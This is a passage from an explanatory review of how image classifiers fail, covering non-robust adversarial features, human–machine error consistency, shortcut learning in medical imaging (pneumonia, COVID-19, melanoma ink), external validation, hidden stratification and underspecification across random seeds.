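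In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked each new label at random, so visible features had almost no connection with the labels. In the other, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so that every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from visible features in that version would call real dogs cats and score close to zero.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
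|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even with fixed wrong labels, the network got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the faint changes, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable partly because they use signals that predict the label well but that people do not notice. This would also explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another, because both would have learned the same faint patterns from similar data.

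Several critics have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels and accounts for a small part of its accuracy. His finding does not apply to the version with fixed labels, where the visible information is misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights, and treats them separately from images that exploit patterns in the data.

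The word "invisible" may also be too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did well above chance on most of the images. This is weaker than predicting the mistakes in advance, because the participants knew that a machine had labelled the pictures and chose from a set of answers.

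### Measuring whether two observers miss the same images

Odd poses and repainted cats are special cases. To compare mistakes in general, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency. Two observers label the same images, and the researchers record how often they are both right or both wrong. Accurate observers will often agree by luck, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

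c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If two observers are each right 75% of the time, c_exp is 0.625. If they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the images, κ is 0.175 / 0.375 = 0.47. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they miss exactly the same images.

On the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's surface, the average κ between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50 it was 0.068, little more than chance, and between people and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the primate visual system, it was 0.066. But κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks shared far more of their mistakes than two people did.

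*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) made a larger comparison, covering 52 models, 90 people and 17 sets of altered images. The best models had caught up with people in accuracy on most of the sets, but they still made mistakes on different images than people did. On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and the shape-against-surface pictures, however, more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes. CLIP came closest to people overall. Networks trained to resist adversarial images relied more on shape, as people do, but rotating images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

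### Do newer models err more like people?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the 2021 results with margins of error. The gap between people and machines remained, but the margins were too wide to clearly separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. The paper also showed that κ is hard to interpret when accuracies differ. For example, κ is 0 whenever one observer makes no mistakes and the other makes some. A model can therefore look less human simply because it has become more accurate than people.

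*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that as networks reached or passed human accuracy, their resemblance to primate vision stopped growing on three benchmarks and in some cases shrank. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) grouped distorted images by how hard people found them. Of the models tested, vision-language models made the most human-like mistakes on both mildly and severely distorted images, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old.

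The best recent commercial models have come closer to making human-like mistakes on at least one task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models to name 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also tried to name. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between people, and the other 30 reached a median of 78% of that level. ResNet-50 came nowhere near this on the shape-against-surface pictures, but silhouettes are one of the kinds of image on which accurate models already made human-like mistakes in 2021. Eighty images is also a small sample, since Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 per observer. On the study's other tasks, such as picking the odd colour out of three, the ranking of the models changed considerably.

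Although people cannot foresee these mistakes, they can often catch them. Suppose two observers are each right on 75% of a set of images. If their κ is 0.711, the value found between two networks, both are wrong on about 20% of the images. That figure falls to 12% at 0.331, the κ found between two people, and to 8% at 0.068, the κ found between a person and ResNet-50. A person checking a network would therefore notice many errors that a second network would miss, provided the person has time to look at the image and does so before seeing the first network's answer.

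## What do classifiers rely on instead of the object itself?

Besides the object's texture and faint pixel patterns, a classifier can rely on something outside the object, such as the ground an animal stands on or a mark in the corner of an X-ray. Geirhos and colleagues note that most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well on held-out photographs by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. One network made the opposite error and labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

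When a classifier relies on something other than the object itself, researchers often call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions in human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was following the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when it could not see the questioner's face.

### Why easily learned features win

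A network might use the grass because any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss. But the cow also predicts the label, so this doesn't explain why a network would mostly ignore it. That depends on how training changes the weights.

Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ for the shortcut and x₂ for the object itself. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that both inputs always agree with the label but the shortcut's signal is ten times stronger, so that x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y. Both weights start at zero. With the usual loss, each training step changes a weight by

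Δwᵢ = η (1 − p) y xᵢ

where η is a small constant called the learning rate and *p* is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the correct label. The weight w₁ grows ten times as fast as w₂. Since the object's input is also ten times weaker, the object contributes only a hundredth as much to the score as the shortcut does.

The factor (1 − p) then slows the learning of both weights. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the classifier gives the correct label a 99% probability. By then w₁ is about 4.55 and w₂ about 0.455. On a picture without the shortcut, the classifier is only 51% confident in the correct label. On a picture where the shortcut goes with the wrong class, it picks the wrong label with 99% confidence.

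Geirhos and colleagues describe a tendency in deep networks to rely on simple predictors. The usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one, and the usual training procedure favours simple functions, especially at a high learning rate. In some experiments, networks based their decisions on a single predictive pixel and ignored everything else. Similarly, an animal that has learned that a flash of light means food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts food equally well.

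*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews later work that also suggests networks tend to learn easier features instead of the object's features when the easier ones are enough to classify correctly. Some researchers have used this tendency on purpose by adding calculated noise to training pictures. A network trained on those pictures performs very poorly on ordinary ones, probably because the noise is easier to learn than the objects.

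Geirhos and colleagues go further and write that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. This is hard to test because what counts as easy depends on the network's design, its training data, the loss and the training procedure, and they admit that researchers understand how these interact only in simple cases. Without an independent measure of easiness, the claim is nearly circular, since whatever a network learns would count as the easiest solution. Engineers can expect a network to learn shortcuts but can rarely predict which ones.

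### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector would work at other hospitals, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
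| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

The researchers offer two reasons for the gap. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels also differed. All came from radiologists' written reports, but people read the reports for Indiana, while software read them for the other two systems. The Mount Sinai software counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

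Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into training, validation and test groups, with no patient in more than one group, and kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table shows each version's AUROC on each test set.

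| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The versions trained at one hospital system did worse at the other. The version trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.815 at Indiana. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised a false alarm on 29% of the pooled images without pneumonia and on 77% of such images at Indiana.

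In the last row of the table, the network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images, although the pooled set consisted entirely of these two groups. It did about as well on each hospital system's images as the version trained on that system alone.

### How far the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

A model can do better on the pooled test by identifying which hospital system an X-ray came from. For example, it could ignore the patient and give every Mount Sinai X-ray a score of 0.342 and every NIH X-ray 0.012, the pneumonia rates of the two systems. Two images from the same system would always tie, and the AUROC counts a tie as half right.

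Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images (91.47%), and NIH supplied the other 1,353 (8.53%). Of the 138,648 negative images, 27,881 (20.11%) came from Mount Sinai and 110,767 (79.89%) from NIH. A random pair of one positive and one negative image can therefore have four combinations of sources.

| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Credit | Contribution to AUROC |
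|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.9147 × 0.7989 = 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.9147 × 0.2011 = 0.184 | ½ | 0.092 |
| NIH | NIH | 0.0853 × 0.7989 = 0.068 | ½ | 0.034 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.0853 × 0.2011 = 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.857 |

After outside reviewers had read their analysis, Zech and colleagues ran the same trivial model and got 0.861 (margin of error 0.855 to 0.866). Their result differs slightly from the calculation above because they used only the 30,450 test images, while the calculation uses all 154,516 images from the two systems. The trivial model had no information about a patient's lungs, yet it scored higher than the real network did at Indiana.

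The same table shows where the real network's 0.931 could have come from. Suppose that it ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and that within each system it ranked images as well as its separate scores indicate. Its pooled AUROC would be

0.731 × 1 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 + 0.017 × 0 = 0.929

which is almost exactly what Zech and colleagues measured. This doesn't prove that the network worked that way, but its pooled score contains little that needs another explanation. A radiologist at Mount Sinai gains nothing from software that recognises Mount Sinai, because all the patients there share that feature. For that radiologist the relevant figure is 0.805.

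### How a network can recognise a hospital

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images.

One visible clue to the hospital was the small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. But removing the tokens would not have been enough to hide the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and calculated what the network would answer from each region alone. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that scanner settings, image processing or file compression leave traces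 across the whole picture.

A network could also tell departments apart within a single hospital. It correctly sorted all 6,254 test images, which were portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so knowing the department could also help predict pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

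A network that can recognise the hospital may not rely on it, so Zech and colleagues tested this too. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each hospital system. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the cases were split differently between the two systems. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC on pooled test images | AUROC at Indiana |
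|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled images and the worse it did at Indiana. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the two scores were nearly equal. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates. The individual Indiana figures are less certain because they rest on 39 pneumonia cases, and their margins of error are about 0.07 to 0.10 in each direction.

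### COVID-19 X-ray models

The hospital was a strong clue to the label in the pneumonia data, but in much of the early COVID-19 data the source of an image predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many published models had trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Every pair in the calculation above would then have a positive image from one source and a negative image from the other, so a model that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 1.

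DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that research groups were publishing instructions for building their models but not the trained models. The team therefore built a representative network and trained hundreds of variations of it. They assembled one dataset as the published work had, with 408 COVID-positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They took both the positive and negative images for the other dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts.

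DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks did about equally well on held-out images from their own dataset, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On images from the other dataset they scored 0.76 and 0.70, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The Spanish data did not solve the problem, perhaps because the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years.

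To find the shortcuts, the team first made heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left-right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to assess COVID-19. The team then trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the edges of the images.

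Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they put the marker from a positive image onto a negative one, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the drop. The performance of simpler networks dropped just as much, so network size was not the cause. A patient can test positive and have a normal X-ray, so the labels might have meant different things in the two datasets, but the drop remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is a rough estimate, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work at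 other hospitals and so don't cause a drop.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove the obvious shortcuts before training by using images as close to the raw scans as they could get and cropping them to the lungs. They trained a network on COVID-19 cases from a German hospital and other pneumonia cases from the NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from others. The second score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the network had learned features specific to its sources that were misleading elsewhere. When both classes of training images came from the same region of Spain, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63.

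Ben Ahmed and colleagues showed that a shortcut was likely but could not identify it, and their heatmaps were inconclusive. They did find an obvious shortcut in about a dozen published studies by other groups, which had compared COVID-19 patients, whose average age was above 40, with children aged one to five. A network could have separated the two groups by rib cage size.

Better data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90, but the retrained models scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on 11,204 images from hospitals in Leeds, and between 0.59 and 0.71 on 852 images from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

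Heatmaps for the best model highlighted the lower lungs, as a doctor would expect, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The model may also have relied on the direction of the X-ray. Staff take the image from front to back when a patient is too ill for the standard position, and 83% of the positive training images were taken this way, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The best model raised more false alarms on these images. Harkness and colleagues also retrained the three best models on images cropped to the lungs, but their overall performance did not improve. Cropping removes the annotations but leaves tubes, wires and bone density visible.

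Shortcuts do not explain all of these errors. The Granada hospital counted an X-ray as positive only if it was taken within 24 hours of a positive test, while the British data allowed up to four weeks, so some of the drop in Spain may come from this difference in labeling. COVID-19 also looks like other kinds of pneumonia on X-rays. In a group of Leeds patients that excluded anyone with another kind of pneumonia, the best model's AUROC was 0.88.

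*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined the datasets instead of the models. The researchers trained "detectives", networks that each respond to a single property such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether these could separate positive from negative X-rays. The detectives could do so in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because each detective tests for only one property, this result does not rule out other shortcuts in those three datasets.

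Doctors seem to have diagnosed few patients, if any, with these models. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors probably used them rarely or never, since they relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still names shortcut learning as a major reason why the first year of the pandemic produced no clinically viable X-ray models, and says that more training data does not necessarily help.

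### Ink on skin lesions

A shortcut has also turned up in a product already on the market. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier that was trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink.

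| Images | Melanomas flagged | Harmless moles flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped to the lesion | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink marks raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so it fell only a little, but more than three times as many harmless moles passed the threshold. A patient might have had needless surgery because of the ink.

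This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers photographed each lesion twice and only the ink changed. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the ink. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned this link because melanomas in the training images were marked with ink more often than harmless moles were. Cropping helped here but not in the COVID-19 study, probably because the ink lay beside the lesion, while many of the clues in a chest X-ray lie across the lungs.

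Classifiers may also rely on rulers, because a doctor may be more likely to measure a lesion that looks dangerous. The evidence for this is less direct than for ink. An overlapping team in Heidelberg has since examined whether two other features of such photographs affect market-approved classifiers. Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues studied the scale bars that some cameras add (*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*), and Kommoss, Winkler and colleagues studied the dark edge that a round lens leaves (*Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*).

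### The horse and the source tag

Shortcuts also turn up in ordinary photographs that researchers have used for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 classes, and both models recognised horses very accurately.

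The neural network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Hardly any other pictures had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed it in a collection too large for people to look through. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

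The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, continuing the sky, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The team had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it with SpRAy, a program that sorts a class's heatmaps into groups for a person to inspect. For horses, SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles.

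There is no sharp line between a shortcut and useful context. A hurdle in an image does make a horse more likely, and people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. But Geirhos and colleagues note that people's answers suffer much less than classifiers' do when the surroundings are missing.

### Famous stories with weaker evidence

Two of the best-known examples of shortcut learning are less well supported than the cases above. In the first, an army trains a neural network to detect tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Geirhos and colleagues call this "the tank legend", and their source is a web page by the writer Gwern Branwen with "urban legend" in its title. Such a failure could happen, but the story should not count as evidence that it did.

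In a 2016 experiment, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They chose training pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, because they wanted a bad classifier to test whether explanations of its predictions help people notice that something is wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues' favourite example from animal research is also thinly sourced. Rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which their eyes can barely detect, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. The paper's footnote traces the story to a conversation in the early 1990s, which the other party confirmed by email in 2019.

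## Why does ordinary testing miss these faults?

Most of the classifiers that relied on hospital marks, source tags or surgical ink had done well on held-out images. A random split gives the test set the same hospitals, scanners and habits as the training set, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. Cross-validation, which averages scores over several different splits, does not help because every split contains the shortcut in about the same proportion.

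### A held-out test shares the training data's shortcuts

External validation can expose a shortcut if the shortcut fails at the new hospital, as the pneumonia detector's did. The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average in external tests, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

A recent test on CT scans is one of the exceptions. In 2020 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a contest to detect pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. It published 9,446 labelled scans for the contest, but the contest did not include external validation. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, tested the second-placed model on scans from 1,038 patients at a university hospital in Dresden, 511 of whom had a clot.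 The model's AUROC was 0.94 in Dresden, compared with 0.89 in the developer's own evaluation. At a threshold of 0.50, it detected 80% of the clots and correctly cleared 97% of the patients without one.

The model evidently did not depend on features that only the contest scans had. But the higher score does not mean that it works better in Dresden, because the Dresden scans may have been easier. The researchers left out patients whose radiology reports were ambiguous, and they used slices 1 mm thick, compared with 2 to 3 mm in the contest scans. They also rechecked the 17 patients without a recorded clot whom the model had flagged. Five did have a clot that was missing from the original labels, two remained unclear, and ten were false alarms, including one in which the model mistook a chest drain for a clot.

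External validation can also miss a shortcut altogether if, as DeGrave and colleagues warn, the new hospital's images contain it too.

Many developers have no outside data at all. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate the external score without any. They shuffle the pixels of every training image at random, in a new order on each pass through the data. This destroys every shape and leaves only the histogram, meaning how many pixels there are of each brightness. No doctor could diagnose anything from such an image. They then train a second model on the shuffled images, and count whatever it scores above guessing as the work of shortcuts:

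estimated external AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

The table gives some of their results. The estimates can differ by 0.01 from what the formula gives, because the published scores are rounded.

| Training data | Outside test data | Ordinary AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
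| Stanford chest X-rays | Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Boston and NIH chest X-rays | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT scans | Radiotherapy planning scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Another hospital | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all the data, which also included lung sounds and hospital discharge notes, the ordinary test overstated the external AUROC by 0.20 on average, while the estimate understated it by 0.04. The model trained on both Boston and NIH X-rays did worse at Stanford than the model trained on Boston X-rays alone, perhaps because it learned separate shortcuts for each source.

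The method assumes that nothing in the histogram is a real sign of disease. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that obesity, for example, could alter an X-ray's histogram and is also a true risk factor for an enlarged heart. For the heart tracings, the estimate was 0.18 too low. The estimate can also be too high, because the method misses any shortcut that leaves the histogram unchanged. A shuffled model should score at least 0.5, so the estimate can hardly ever exceed the ordinary score, and the method could not have predicted the improvement in Dresden. For the X-rays and CT scans, the estimate was never off by more than 0.06, so the method can usefully warn a developer who has no outside data, but it does not replace a test at the hospital that will use the model.

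### Averages hide slices

A model can also fail badly on a small group of images without lowering its overall score much. Suppose that 2% of the images are of a rare kind and the model gets half of them right, while it gets 96% of the others right. Its total accuracy is

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.951

or 95.1%, less than one point below what it would score if the rare kind did not exist. A test set of 1,000 images would contain only 20 of them, so even an engineer who looked at that group separately would have a margin of error of about 22 points in each direction.

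The Dresden results contain such a slice. Hahlbohm and colleagues report how many clots of each size the model missed, which gives the following sensitivities.

| Location of the clot | Patients | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arteries of the lung | 136 | 136 | 100% |
| Medium branches only | 303 | 248 | 82% |
| Smallest branches only | 72 | 27 | 38% |
| All | 511 | 411 | 80% |

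The contest covered clots only down to the medium branches, so the developer had not trained the model to find the smallest ones. Doctors disagree about how much the smallest clots matter, but these clots may be more likely to recur. Hahlbohm and colleagues also give a misleading AUROC of 0.48 for them, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It measures how well the model's score for "any clot" separates these 72 patients from everybody else, including 439 patients with larger clots, who ought to score higher. Even a model that ranked patients with the smallest clots above all the healthy patients and below all those with larger clots would get an AUROC of only 527/966, or 0.55.

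*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its name in medicine. Hidden stratification means that a class contains groups of cases that nobody has labelled separately and a model may handle very differently. The paper's main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube that lets the air out.

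A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain.

| X-rays | AUROC | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
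| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so patients whom doctors had already treated dominated the overall score. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Neither the overall AUROC nor a larger test set from the same source would have revealed this.

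Shortcuts are only one cause of weak slices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Another network, which classified X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands as "normal" or "abnormal", had an AUROC of 0.98 on images that showed metal implants but 0.76 on images of worn joints. Inaccurate labels were part of the cause, since radiologists had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. The researchers say the lower score on worn joints probably has little clinical importance, because a worn joint is rarely an urgent finding.

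*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear drain effect in a newer vision-language model for chest X-rays. A simple classifier trained on the model's embeddings had an AUROC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a gap of 0.028 compared with 0.17 in the earlier study. But software had produced the drain labels for patients whose lungs had not collapsed, and when the researchers checked five of these images, three labelled "no drain" did show one. Such errors make the comparison less reliable, so the small gap is weak evidence that the newer model avoids the shortcut.

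To find such faults, medical researchers routinely score systems separately by age, sex and other recorded attributes, but according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), this check cannot find faults that depend on a property of the image that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that the groups that matter to doctors often do not match the information developers have. The NIH data, for example, did not record drains until a radiologist went through the images. Programs that automatically search for groups of images on which a system performs poorly can shorten this work, but a person still has to decide what the images in a group have in common.

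### Models with equal scores can behave differently

The same training pipeline can produce different models depending on the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights or the order of the training pictures, or both. A pipeline is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

The seed can determine which rule a model follows. In the earlier classifier with two inputs, x₁ stands for the shortcut and x₂ for the object. Suppose both signals are now equally strong, so that x₁ = x₂ = y in every training picture. Each training step then adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them never changes. One run starts with w₁ = −0.1 and w₂ = 0.1, another starts with the two values swapped, and both stop when the weights add up to 4. The first run ends with w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 2.1, and the second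 with w₁ = 2.1 and w₂ = 1.9. On held-out pictures from the original source, both models give the same scores and are always right, with 98% confidence, so no such test can distinguish them. On a picture where the shortcut goes with the wrong class, the score is (w₂ − w₁) × y, which is 0.2y for the first model and −0.2y for the second, so the first gets every such picture right and the second gets every one wrong.

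D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this effect in real systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020). They trained the same network on the same data many times, changing only the random seed. After confirming that the models did about equally well on the standard test, they ran them all on stress tests, sets of images that each probe one kind of change. If the scores spread out much more on a stress test than on the standard test, a model's standard score does not determine how well it will handle that change.

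D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested ImageNet classifiers on the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C and the odd viewpoints of ObjectNet. Models that were equally accurate on ImageNet differed substantially on some kinds of damage. The researchers count ObjectNet as a second case of such variation, since accuracy there can vary more between models than it does on ImageNet. They also tested models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, and found that the random seed used in training affected how well the models worked across types of camera. A similar test of skin-disease models on different skin types was less conclusive.

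Other groups have since measured the same thing. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* trained a network five times, with different random seeds, to outline growths in pictures of the bowel. The score, which measures overlap with a doctor's outline on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.006 on familiar datasets and 0.014 to 0.020 on two unfamiliar ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. All runs started from identical CLIP weights and differed only in the order of the training pictures. In the two setups that did best on unfamiliar shapes, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the rest on all three unfamiliar test sets.

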